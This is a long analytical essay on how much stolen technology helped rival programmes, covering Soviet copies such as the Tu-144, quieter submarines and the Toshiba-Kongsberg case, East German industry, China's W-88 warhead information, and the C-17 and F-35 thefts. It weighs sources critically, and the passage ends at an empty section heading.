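Soviet managers tended to exaggerate the savings from foreign technology to look important. They also wanted more of it, and they did not have to weigh its cost as a Western company would. The economist Philip Hanson notes in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that money did not constrain a Soviet enterprise that wanted foreign machinery, because once the planners had approved an item, they also supplied the funds. If the same was true of requests to the spies, a long list of requests is poor evidence that the items were worth what they cost.

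The cost of the program raises doubts about the claimed savings of 1.4 billion rubles between 1976 and 1980. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that in the late 1970s the commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy Western hardware and documents. At that rate, it would have reserved about 2.5 billion rubles over the five years, about 1.1 billion more than it claimed to have saved. The collectors may not have spent it all, since they met only about a third of the requests each year, and the claimed savings leave out capital costs and the value of better weapons. Even so, the figures do not show that the program saved money overall. The savings are also easy to confuse with the purchasing fund. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, a news report, put the yearly savings at about 500 million rubles, which is the size of the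 fund, while the estimated savings for 1980 were about 400 million.

Officials also disagreed about how successful the collectors were. Weiss writes that Line X, the KGB branch that stole technology, met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, while the 1985 paper gives about one-third a year for the whole program. Line X may have done better than the other collectors, or Weiss may have counted requirements that took several years to meet. Neither figure measures how useful the material was.

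Most of the savings in 1980 were in long-term research for weapons of the late 1980s and early 1990s, so when the savings were estimated, it was too early to know whether those weapons would enter service sooner.

Microelectronics offers a partial check on the Soviet claims, because outsiders could compare Soviet products with Western ones. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense said the Western lead had fallen from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years, largely because of the acquired equipment. But according to Weiss, Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed the West in computers and microelectronics by 15 years. The two estimates may cover different products, and Sagdeev was particularly struck that his country had no supercomputer of its own. If he was closer to the truth, a decade of buying and copying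 had done little to close the gap. Copying Western chips could help Soviet engineers keep up, but Western companies were already designing newer ones by the time a copy was in production.

American officials who had read Vetrov's files disagreed about how serious the losses were. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) quotes a former Pentagon security official who thought the thefts had cut America's lead in half. Another former official recalled that the FBI considered the losses overstated. The article also claims that some Soviet copies, such as the Kirov-class cruiser, were launched before the American systems they were based on. This could happen if the Soviets took a design while the Americans were still developing it, but the claim is hard to check because the article does not identify the American system behind the Kirov.

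Theft also exposed the Soviets to sabotage. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States use Vetrov's lists to supply the Soviets with altered versions of what they wanted. According to Weiss, faulty chips reached Soviet military equipment, defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft. He thought the plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. Weiss is describing the success of his own idea, so his account needs some caution. Still, if the Soviets had to check stolen designs for deliberate errors, they would have lost some of the time that stealing was supposed to save.

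### Concorde's Soviet rival

The Soviet Tu-144 supersonic airliner looked enough like Concorde for Western newspapers to call it "Concordski". Soviet agents had collected Concorde material. In 1965 the French police arrested the head of the Paris office of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, who had plans of Concorde's brakes, landing gear and airframe.

The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. Stolen drawings may have helped it fly first, but the similar shapes are weak evidence of copying, since any aircraft designed to carry passengers at twice the speed of sound will tend to have a slender body and a triangular wing. Tupolev's designers also made many choices of their own, such as using different engines.

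The Tu-144 was a failure as an airliner. One crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, and Aeroflot carried passengers on it for only about seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978, while Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. The Soviet engines burned too much fuel because the early versions needed afterburners, which spray extra fuel into the exhaust, to stay above the speed of sound. Concorde could cruise without them. In the late 1970s the Soviets were still asking Western companies for help with engine controls and air intakes. They had drawings of Concorde more than ten years earlier, but the drawings did not enable them to build an efficient engine or control it. Metallurgy was another weakness, and Gilli and Gilli blame it for the poor results.

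A former spy suggested on British television in 1981 that the Soviets might have received false information about Concorde and that this might have contributed to the Paris crash, but the claim remains speculation. Even an accurate copy would have struggled commercially, since Concorde itself, though a technical success, sold only to the national airlines of the two countries that built it.

### Quieter submarines

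The Soviets seem to have learned from spies what they needed to fix in their submarines, then found machinery that could help them fix it. Navies track submerged submarines mainly by sound. A propeller blade moving fast through water can create bubbles that collapse loudly, especially if the blade's surface is uneven. Pumps, gears and turbines inside the hull also make noise, so a better propeller would solve only part of the problem.

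Soviet submarines were loud, and for a long time the Soviets hadn't seemed to "give a damn" about noise, Ira Dyer, an acoustics expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1987, according to The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine*. The usual explanation for why they began making them quieter is John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who, with help from family members and others, sold secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years. His information let the Soviets read American naval messages and learn how easily the Americans could follow Soviet submarines. The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020) reports that some naval circles called the much quieter Victor III class the "Walker" submarines.

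A nickname is weak evidence of why Soviet designers changed their approach, but the timing fits. Walker began spying in the late 1960s and the first Victor III entered service in the late 1970s, which would have allowed time to design and build it. He mainly gave the Soviets a reason to make quietness a priority, but he could not supply the machinery for making a quieter propeller.

In 1980 the Soviets asked Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, for machines that could cut advanced propellers, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The Western allies and Japan had agreed not to sell such equipment to communist countries, so Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker that made the computer controls, disguised the machines as less advanced ones. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes four two-storey machines that cost $17.4 million in all and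 could control movement along nine axes at once. A propeller blade curves and twists along its whole length, so a machine that can keep adjusting the angle of the cutter leaves a smoother surface. The machines reached the Soviet Union in 1983 and 1984.

American officials said that the sale had compromised Western security by enabling the Soviets to make quieter propellers. A Tokyo court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but it did not have to decide how much quieter the submarines had become. The convictions covered only parts and software supplied after the sale. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed by the time police arrested the executives, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

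Toshiba argued that the Soviets already had the technology because they had submarine equipment from France, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba*. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Norwegian police found some support for the argument. They found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Many went to military plants, which used them to make nuclear arms and propellers for hard-to-detect submarines.

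The Victor III class is further evidence against giving Toshiba most of the credit. The first of these submarines was at sea several years before the Japanese machines arrived, so its quietness must have come from other sources. The machines could still have made later submarines quieter, or helped the Soviets make good propellers faster and more consistently. Measuring the effect would require noise readings from similar submarines with propellers cut before and after 1984, but navies keep these readings secret.

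The imported tools as a whole were probably more important than the four from Toshiba. The Soviets may have wanted quieter submarines for years before they could make the propellers, and if so, a machine from any country that could cut them would have saved time. The Toshiba machines saved only the extra time the Soviets would have needed to get the same results with machines they already had or could buy elsewhere.

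### What spying did for East German industry

Most of these examples rely on sources with a stake in the answer. Glitz and Meyersson's study of information sent by informants in the West to the Stasi, the East German security service, is more independent, but it covers civilian industry, not weapons.

Productivity in their study means total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labor and capital. It rises when an industry gets more from the same workers and machines, for example by using a stolen chemical process, but not when the industry just hires more workers or buys more machines. The economists measured how much the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed in the industries that received more information, and used this to calculate how wide the gap would have been without spying. Comparing industries within one country helps separate the effect of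 espionage from events that affected the whole East German economy.

By their figure of 13.3 percent, if East German productivity was half the West German level at the end of the Cold War, it would have been about 43 percent of that level without the spying. At an assumed growth rate of 2 percent a year, East Germany would have needed about seven years to make up the difference. This is a large return, though it took two decades of spying to build up. The exact size is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, which the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* summarizes, found that the average productivity gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger without espionage. The results were similar when the economists measured productivity as output per worker.

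The estimate may be biased because the Stasi did not distribute information at random. If it collected most for industries that planners were already favoring with money and good staff, some of the improvement would have happened without espionage, and the estimate would be too high. It would be too low if the spies concentrated on industries that were falling behind for other reasons.

Espionage replaced some of East Germany's own research, so an estimate that assumes the country would have done no more research without the spies overstates the gain. Stolen information may also have become less useful over time, because engineers who do less research are less able to use the information they receive. But East Germany was short of money and skilled people, and it may have been right to copy a proven process and use what it saved elsewhere.

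## American warhead designs and China's nuclear forces

In April 1999, American intelligence agencies released the findings of a study of what China had gained by spying on American nuclear weapons laboratories. They concluded that stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's development of future nuclear weapons, but could not separate its contribution from that of published research and China's own work. A month later, a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published much stronger claims.

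China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb a little over two years later. By the late 1990s about 20 of its missiles could reach the United States. They stood in fixed silos, which an enemy could target in advance, and carried heavy warheads of several megatons. China wanted to add missiles on trucks and submarines, which are harder to find but need lighter warheads.

The United States had spent decades making its warheads smaller and lighter. Its most advanced warhead, the W-88, is carried by Trident missiles on American submarines. In *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, the physicist Richard Garwin put its yield at about 500 kilotons, some 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The warhead fits inside a reentry vehicle, a cone less than six feet tall that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere.

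### The Cox committee's evidence

The Cox Committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88. It judged that the theft had saved China "years of effort and resources" by giving it designs that worked and helping it avoid unproductive lines of research. In the overview of its report, the committee said that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own". This comparison concerned only designs, and the committee acknowledged that the United States had an overwhelming advantage in deployed nuclear forces.

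Much of the public evidence about the W-88 came from one document. In 1995 someone approached the CIA outside China and handed over an official Chinese document, marked secret, that contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on five other American warheads. The CIA later determined that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, but its analysts still judged that the document contained American design information. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the dispute, dates the document to 1988 and lists guesses about why China released it. China may have wanted to make its deterrent more credible or to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or it may have blundered. The document is good evidence that China had some classified information, but not of how much, because Chinese intelligence could choose what to reveal.

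The committee argued that China had needed the help because it had conducted too few nuclear tests to develop advanced warheads on its own. China conducted 45 between 1964 and 1996, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. But China had moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb very quickly, so it evidently learned a lot from each test. Garwin notes that Britain also conducted 45, although Britain had legal access to American designs from 1958. China had good reason to want foreign information when it was conducting fewer than two tests a year, but the number of tests can't establish how much of that information it used.

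The committee conceded that the acceleration was hard to assess "because so much is unknown". Two senior Energy Department officials had given Congress sharply different accounts of the damage, and the committee relied heavily on the more pessimistic one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*. All the committee's members approved the report. But one of them, John Spratt, said it was "a reach" to claim that China's design information matched America's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. In the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he partly blamed haste for statements that "will not stand scrutiny".

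### The damage assessment and the Jeremiah review

The committee had recommended a damage assessment when it finished its classified report at the end of 1998. Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer, led a team of analysts from several agencies and weapons designers from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. He told them to distinguish what they knew from what they did not know, could not know, judged from evidence or speculated, according to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999).

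The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* state that China obtained "at least basic design information" on several modern American reentry vehicles, including the W-88's. The analysts did not know whether China had any blueprints, but they thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads. They judged that the theft had let China "focus successfully down critical paths", meaning promising lines of research. Soviet spies had given Kurchatov the same kind of help.

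A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the experts could determine neither how much China had got from espionage nor how important it was. They could not separate the contribution of espionage to China's progress from that of conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified American documents, foreign scientists and China's own research. A Chinese designer might have found a hint in a declassified paper, confirmed it from a stolen one and then worked out the details himself. An analyst could not have told from the finished warhead which source had mattered most. In one case the Cox Committee described, Chinese scientists pressed an American visitor for the solution to a weapons problem. He offered an analogy instead and immediately realized that they had understood more than he intended. No document changed hands, so an investigator looking for stolen files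 would have found nothing.

Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led a panel of six outside experts who reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), they added that China still had "major gaps" in its weapons program. They also thought that losing secrets had become more serious as the United States cut its research, because it had long relied on new research to stay ahead of countries that used them. The panel's agreement adds some weight to the findings, but the director of the CIA chose its members, and they had only a few weeks to check the work.

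A presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman also endorsed the assessment in June 1999. It rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that China had nearly duplicated the W-88.

Investigators never publicly established how the W-88 information reached China. They concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapons codes to an unclassified computer system. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information. No public evidence shows that his files reached China. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FBI shifted its attention to the Pentagon and its contractors after intelligence agencies concluded that Chinese spies had acquired more secrets about missiles than about nuclear warheads.

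### What a warhead description leaves out

A modern thermonuclear warhead has two stages. X-rays from a small atomic explosion in the primary compress and ignite the secondary, which produces much of the energy. Chinese designers had understood this principle since the 1960s. They could learn from a description of the W-88 how small and light such a weapon could be for a given yield, and roughly how the Americans had arranged its components. This would have helped them decide which designs were worth one of their few tests.

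Even with a stolen American design, China would still have had to build the warhead. Garwin listed other parts it would need: the firing and fuzing systems, the electronics, and storage for tritium, a gas that boosts the primary stage. He thought these might hold China back more than the two explosive stages. China would also have lacked tacit knowledge, and that lack had slowed earlier efforts to copy the American bomb.

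Stolen computer codes are also hard to use without test data. Designers use codes to simulate an explosion, but the calculations are only approximate, so they adjust some of the numbers until the results match real tests. The corrected code should work well for similar warheads but may give wrong results for different ones. A country that stole an American code without the American test results could not easily tell which warheads it was reliable for. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, wrote that no nation would stockpile a weapon "based on another nation's computer codes".

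The Cox Committee thought that China had few computer codes of its own and would want American ones. It named three that China had already acquired. In *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique published by Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky replied that all three were openly available codes for reactor engineering.

China also had little reason to copy the W-88 exactly. The weapon's narrow cone makes it very accurate, which matters for destroying enemy missile silos but not for threatening cities, which is what China's small force was meant to do. The cone also leaves little room for the warhead. Garwin concluded that China would not reproduce the weapon even if it had every detail.

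An earlier theft suggests that stolen design information can be slow to produce a weapon. In the late 1970s China obtained information from Livermore on the W-70, a warhead that the United States also built in a neutron bomb version, which kills more by radiation and less by blast. China tested a neutron bomb about ten years later, in 1988, but never deployed one. Some of that delay was not technical, because China stopped all nuclear testing for 30 months from 1985. In 1995 China was reportedly looking for more American data on the weapon, and some Americans suspected that the 1988 test had gone badly.

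### The Stanford critique and the 1992 test

Panofsky complained mainly that the Cox Committee had not traced any Chinese weapon to a stolen American design. He wrote that China had tested a device that might use principles similar to the W-88's, but that it was thought to be larger and was "not even remotely a copy". He also noted that the W-88 was already old technology. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, answered that its important findings rested almost entirely on classified evidence. That may be true, but the intelligence analysts also had highly classified evidence, and they reached a more cautious conclusion.

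Panofsky also doubted that China could field new warheads, because it had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996. He thought it extremely unlikely that the DF-31, a truck-mounted missile that China first flight-tested in 1999, would carry a new, untested warhead. This objection now looks weaker, because China seems to have tested the warhead before it ended its nuclear tests.

*The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, uses Chinese-language sources to reconstruct each test up to 1996. Schneider (2026) summarizes the results in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*. According to Zhang, China tested a warhead for the DF-31 in 1992 that weighed 210 kilograms and yielded 425 kilotons. He describes it as similar to the W-88 and 80 percent as efficient. By 1996 China had also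 developed a 95-kilogram warhead with a yield of 95 kilotons for a later missile, the DF-41.

Schneider, a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to resume nuclear testing, thinks the heavier warhead, or at least its second stage, could be a Chinese version of the W-88. Zhang largely denies that espionage gave China significant benefits. Similar performance alone doesn't show whether espionage helped China, just as the Tu-144's resemblance to Concorde doesn't show whether it helped the Soviet Union.

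Stolen information could have helped China, since press reports put the loss of the W-88 information between 1984 and 1988, at least four years before the 1992 test. But Chinese scientists told Danny Stillman, who took part in exchanges with them for Los Alamos, that they had begun work on small warheads in the 1970s and that a lack of supercomputers had held them back until a test in September 1992. They had a motive to claim the credit. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, also argues that Americans underestimate China's capacity for independent innovation. He has long experience of nuclear cooperation with China, though some of the suspected losses may have occurred while he ran the laboratory.

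### When the missiles arrived

The Cox Committee expected the DF-31 to enter service as early as 2002, but it entered service in about 2006, some 14 years after the test of its warhead. If the stolen information brought that test forward by two or three years, it probably did not bring the missile into service sooner, because the missile took longer to finish than the warhead. The DF-31 could also carry about 700 kilograms, so even allowing for the weight of the reentry vehicle, it could probably have used a heavier warhead than the one Zhang describes.

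The test ban could have made saving even a little time much more important. China was trying to finish its warhead tests before it signed the treaty, and it held its last declared test in July 1996. Without the theft, the DF-31 warhead could have taken up to about four years longer and still met that deadline. The lighter warhead was still in testing in 1996, so even a short delay might have forced China to give it up, deploy it without enough testing or put off signing the treaty. Nobody has publicly shown that stolen information made the difference, but if it did, it gave China a weapon it might not otherwise have had for many years. American officials say that China has secretly conducted small nuclear tests since then, including one in June 2020, which would make the 1996 deadline less final.

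The intelligence agencies warned in 1999 that American information could help China put several independently aimed warheads on a future mobile missile. In 2023 the head of American nuclear forces said that a version of the DF-31 could carry them. But the agencies had also said that China had been able to do this with its silo missiles "for many years" and had not done so, which suggests that the delay was due more to the lack of a reason than to the lack of a design.

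China's nuclear force grew most quickly long after the suspected thefts. American government assessments put its arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 by 2025, according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026). The exact size is uncertain, and *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) could reach the Pentagon's figure of 600 only by assuming that many of China's new silos already had warheads assigned to them. Compact designs make it easier to put more warheads on each missile, but China also had to build the missiles and silos, and its leaders had to decide they wanted a larger force.

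## The C-17 files and China's Y-20 transport aircraft

American investigators know much more about how China obtained files on Boeing's C-17, a four-engined military transport, than about how it obtained the W-88 information. In March 2016 a Chinese businessman named Su Bin pleaded guilty to helping two hackers steal the C-17 files, and the evidence in his case includes e-mails about which files to take. The court record covers the theft in detail but has much less on what happened to the files in China. Many people assume that they helped China build the Y-20, a similar transport that entered service in July 2016.

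### How Su Bin's group worked

Su owned Lode-Tech, a small Beijing company that supplied equipment for making aircraft cable harnesses, the bundles of wiring that run through an airframe. It also distributed products for foreign aerospace firms. In *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*, Carr (2014) said this work had put Su in an excellent position to judge which data were worth stealing. Canada arrested Su in June 2014, and in 2016 he agreed to go to the United States.

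Su Bin admitted in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* that he conspired with two men in China from October 2008 to May 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors'* gives March 2014 as the end. Su told the two men which people, companies and technologies to target. One of them broke into the companies' computers and e-mailed Su lists of the files he could reach. Su marked the files he wanted, and the hacker took them. Su then translated some of the material into Chinese, and all three men wrote reports on its value.

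On 21 January 2010 the hacker sent Su several lists of C-17 files and asked which were important. Within five days Su sent back a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). At least 19 of the highlighted names referred to testing. Su's training in aviation meant he could steer the hackers away from useless material, as engineers at Soviet design bureaus had done for the KGB. He showed some of the stolen files to experts in China and told the hacker that nobody there had seen such material before.

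The hackers were Chinese military officers. Segal writes in *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* that American officials identified them partly from pictures of their military identity cards attached to intercepted e-mails. The group addressed reports to the Second Department of the Chinese army's General Staff, its military intelligence branch, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*. But Segal also thought much of the correspondence made the hackers sound like freelancers, and he could not tell whether anyone had ordered them to steal the C-17 files. If the Y-20's designers had asked for the files, they probably received them quickly, whereas a group working on its own initiative would still have had to find a buyer.

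In July 2016, a judge in Los Angeles sentenced Su to 46 months in prison and fined him $10,000. Prosecutors had asked for 57 months and a $100,000 fine.

### What they took from Boeing

The hackers claimed to have stolen 630,000 C-17 files, totaling 65 gigabytes, and press accounts usually repeat those figures. In their sentencing brief, prosecutors instead cited one hacker's claim of 85,000 files and did not explain the difference. The FBI confirmed that the group had been inside Boeing's network. According to The Register (2014), an FBI agent found that a long list of C-17 files in Su's e-mails matched the files and folders on Boeing's computers "in extensive detail".

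According to Segal, the stolen material included detailed drawings, wing and fuselage measurements, pipe and electrical wiring layouts, and flight test data. Boeing's servers also held the files needed to make the C-17's component parts, but it is unclear how many of those the hackers took. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reported no evidence that the stolen material included classified information. Engineers can still learn a lot about building an aircraft from unclassified drawings and test reports.

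The lawyers argued about the value of only a tiny part of the stolen files, seven of the C-17's technical orders. These are official Air Force manuals, one of which covers the aircraft's mission computer. The Air Force colonel in charge of the C-17 program estimated that the manuals had cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million to produce, based on the usual number of engineering hours per page and a rate of $200 an hour. An expert for the defense, who had not read the manuals, put the cost at about $742,000.

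Both figures measure US spending, so they don't show how much China saved. A manual for the C-17's mission computer, for example, would be of little use to designers putting a different computer in their own aircraft.

### What Su said the data were worth

The group also stole data on the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters, including the F-35's flight test plan, which Su translated and e-mailed to one of the hackers in May 2012. The plan set out how many aircraft Lockheed Martin would use, how many hours they would fly and which components the company would test. The engineer responsible for it said it took almost 60,000 hours of work to create. Lockheed Martin finished the original in August 2001, years before the F-35 first flew, so a rival could learn from it how to organize a test program but not what the tests had found.

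The group obtained pictures of a training presentation on an F-22 launcher, which pushes missiles out of a bay inside the aircraft. Carrying missiles inside makes the aircraft harder to detect. The presentation contained diagrams, photographs and performance figures, and the engineer who wrote it said a reader could reverse-engineer much of the launcher from it.

The best-known boast in the case is that the stolen data would let China "rapidly catch up with U.S. levels" and "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". The Washington Free Beacon's *China Hacked F-22, F-35* attributes the words to a report by the group. Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) connects them to the F-35, but VICE News connects them to the F-22. Su similarly wrote that stolen information had "extremely vital significance" for speeding up China's development of a military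 technology that prosecutors called only "Project A".

These statements are weak evidence that anyone used the data, though they are good evidence of what the group wanted its readers to believe. Su admitted that he hoped to profit from selling the data, and at least one of his reports also asked for support to acquire more, so he had reason to praise the material even if he thought it was mediocre. He was also predicting how useful the data would be, and after selling a set of files he might never have learned what the buyer did with them.

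Su complained in one e-mail about how little a major Chinese aircraft manufacturer offered, writing "they are too stingy!", according to VICE News. The company may have doubted that the files were worth much. It may also have known that Su had few other customers and could not hold out for a better price. VICE News reports that he repeatedly sold data to state-run companies for cash, but Su told the court that he had earned nothing from the scheme. Prosecutors did not try to prove otherwise in their brief and argued that his intent to profit was enough.

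### Whether the files arrived in time

The first of the four tests of acceleration is timing. China made large aircraft a national priority in 2006 and approved the transport program in 2007. The Y-20 first flew on 26 January 2013 and joined the air force in July 2016.

The hackers reported that they broke into Boeing's internal network "for the first time" in January 2010, according to eWeek. Security Affairs' *Chinese hacker sentenced* dates the attacks on Boeing to probably between 14 January and 20 March that year, while The Daily Beast's *The Friendly Chinese Businessman Who Made Fools of US Defense Contractors* describes three years of access before anyone noticed. In either case, the theft began about three years after China approved the Y-20 and three years before its first flight.

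No reliable public source shows when the Y-20's designers fixed their design. They probably chose its size, wing position and number of engines before 2010, because engineers need those decisions before they can design the structure in detail and order tooling. For the aircraft to fly in January 2013, they would have needed to finish many detailed drawings by about 2011. The C-17 files therefore probably came too late to determine the aircraft's overall shape. They could still have helped with the wiring, pipes and strength of individual parts, and flight test data could have remained useful until 2016.

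The material also took time to reach anyone who could use it. The hackers collected stolen data in what they called "machine rooms" in Hong Kong and Macau, and couriers carried it into mainland China. Someone then had to sort and translate it. Nobody has shown publicly when, or whether, C-17 files reached Xi'an Aircraft, the company that built the Y-20.

### What the resemblance proves

Most people who think China copied the C-17 point to the Y-20's appearance. Business Insider notes similarities from the nose to the tail and says China "likely" used the stolen data, but then says it is unclear whether it did. The Chinese government has denied stealing American technology for its weapons.

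The C-17 and Y-20 both have a wing on top of the fuselage, two engines under each side of the wing, a horizontal stabilizer on top of the tail fin and a loading ramp at the back. The Soviet Il-76, which China had been flying since the 1990s, has the same layout. Designers choose this layout because a high wing keeps the engines away from stones and dirt on rough runways and lets the cargo floor sit close to the ground, and a high tail leaves room for trucks to drive up the ramp. Anyone could also have studied the C-17's shape from photographs, which had been available since its first flight in 1991.

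The Y-20 also differs from the C-17 in ways that a direct copy would not. It is lighter when empty and carries less, about 66 tonnes compared with the C-17's 77. It lacks the upturned wingtips that the C-17 uses to reduce drag. Each side of its main landing gear has three rows of two wheels, while the C-17 has two rows of three. A change in size makes stolen drawings less useful, because engineers have to recalculate the loads on each part and can't just reuse its dimensions.

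If Chinese engineers used the C-17 files, the evidence is more likely to be inside the aircraft, in details such as an unusual pipe route or joint reinforcement. Outsiders have not published a comparison of these details. AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) reports that Su's data has been credited with giving Xi'an Aircraft the insight to develop the Y-20, but it does not say who credited the data or on what evidence.

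### Russian engines and Ukrainian advice

The Y-20 entered service with Russian D-30KP-2 engines, Soviet-designed turbofans of a type China already used on its Il-76s. Each produces about 12 tonnes of thrust, compared with about 18 for each of the C-17's engines. A Y-20 with the Chinese WS-20 engine was first seen flying in late 2020, more than four years after the Y-20 joined the air force.

The stolen files are more likely to have saved time because China bought engines from Russia. The airframe and its systems then probably determined when the aircraft was ready, and the C-17 files were mostly about those. The files could therefore have helped China get its first Y-20s sooner. They probably did not speed up the better version with Chinese WS-20 engines, because Boeing did not make the C-17's engines.

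Xi'an Aircraft also had help from other sources. Antonov, the Ukrainian company that designed the largest Soviet transports, reportedly advised on the Y-20, though its exact contribution is unclear. Its engineers could answer questions and explain their design choices, which Xi'an could not have learned from a stolen drawing. Chinese engineers could also examine their own Il-76s. Whatever they learned from these sources reduced the time that the C-17 files could have saved.

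### How much time the files could have saved

Other military transports offer a rough comparison. The dates below run from the start of full development to the first delivery to an air force.

| Aircraft | Development began | First flight | First delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-17 (United States) | 1985 | 1991 | 1993 | 8 years |
| A400M (Europe) | 2003 | 2009 | 2013 | 10 years |
| C-2 (Japan) | 2001 | 2010 | 2016 | 15 years |
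| Y-20 (China) | 2007 | 2013 | 2016 | 9 years |

The Y-20 took about as long to develop as the C-17 and the A400M, so its schedule does not suggest that the stolen files saved much time, though it does not rule that out. The Y-20 was China's first heavy military transport, so one might have expected its engineers to take longer than Boeing or Airbus. But they also used an existing engine, whereas the A400M needed a new one, and they had much better computers than the Americans had in the 1980s.

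The theft could only have shortened work done after January 2010, and the Y-20 entered service six and a half years later. If the stolen files made that period a tenth shorter than it would otherwise have been, they saved about nine months. A fifth would mean a saving of just over a year and a half. These percentages are assumptions, but the higher one seems generous, because more than half of the period came after the first flight, when China had to test its own aircraft whatever it knew about the C-17.

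The files could have saved some of that time by warning engineers about problems the Americans had already met. In 1992, for example, the C-17's wing broke during a ground test before reaching the load it was supposed to withstand, and the manufacturer had to strengthen it. Engineers who read a report on such a failure could check their own wing for the same weakness before building it. One file Su highlighted was a spreadsheet on C-17 load testing, although what the test involved is unclear from its name.

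No public document shows whether the Y-20's designers used any of the stolen files. The files could plausibly have saved several months, perhaps a year, but China might also have fielded the aircraft on the same date without them.

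## The F-35 data and China's J-31 and J-35 fighters

Su Bin's group stole the F-35's flight test plan, but hackers had broken into the program's computers before his scheme began. In October 2012 China flew the J-31, a stealth fighter that closely resembles the F-35 in appearance. In November 2024 it unveiled the J-35A, a much-changed descendant built for its air force. American officials say that stolen technology helped China build its stealth fighters. Public evidence shows that hackers took F-35 data, but not that Chinese engineers used it on the J-31 or J-35.

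Designers make an aircraft stealthy by shaping it, coating it and controlling its heat so that radar and infrared sensors have trouble detecting it. In 2001, Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35, then usually called the Joint Strike Fighter. It built one version for ordinary runways, another that can land vertically and a third for aircraft carriers.

### What the hackers took

The Wall Street Journal revealed the theft in April 2009. Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in *Computer Spies Breach Fighter-Jet Project* that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. They had entered through the networks of two or three contractors, in 2007 or earlier, and investigators were still finding signs of break-ins in 2008. The intruders also got into the system that diagnoses maintenance problems during flight.

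Investigators traced the break-ins to Chinese internet addresses and recognized digital fingerprints from past attacks. The Chinese embassy denied any involvement. The investigators could not tell exactly which files were stolen, because the intruders had encrypted the data as they copied it.

Officials told the Journal that the most sensitive material, including the aircraft's flight controls and sensors, was on computers with no internet connection. Lockheed said that to its knowledge nobody had ever breached its classified information, according to Fox News' *Official*, but it did not specifically deny losing less sensitive files. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did hackers break into a top-secret USAF program?* reported that a Pentagon spokesman said he was "not aware of any specific concerns".

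Frank Kendall, the Pentagon official who conceded in 2013 that theft was saving America's adversaries time, told the same hearing that he was "not at all confident" about the protection of unclassified information, according to Federal News Network's *Cyber thieves swipe Pentagon plans*. In 2016 hackers broke into an Australian company that worked on the F-35. The program said they had obtained only unclassified data, but Australian authorities said it included detailed schematics, Morris (2017) reported. Australia did not identify the hackers, who may have been Chinese.

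### Where the 50 terabytes came from

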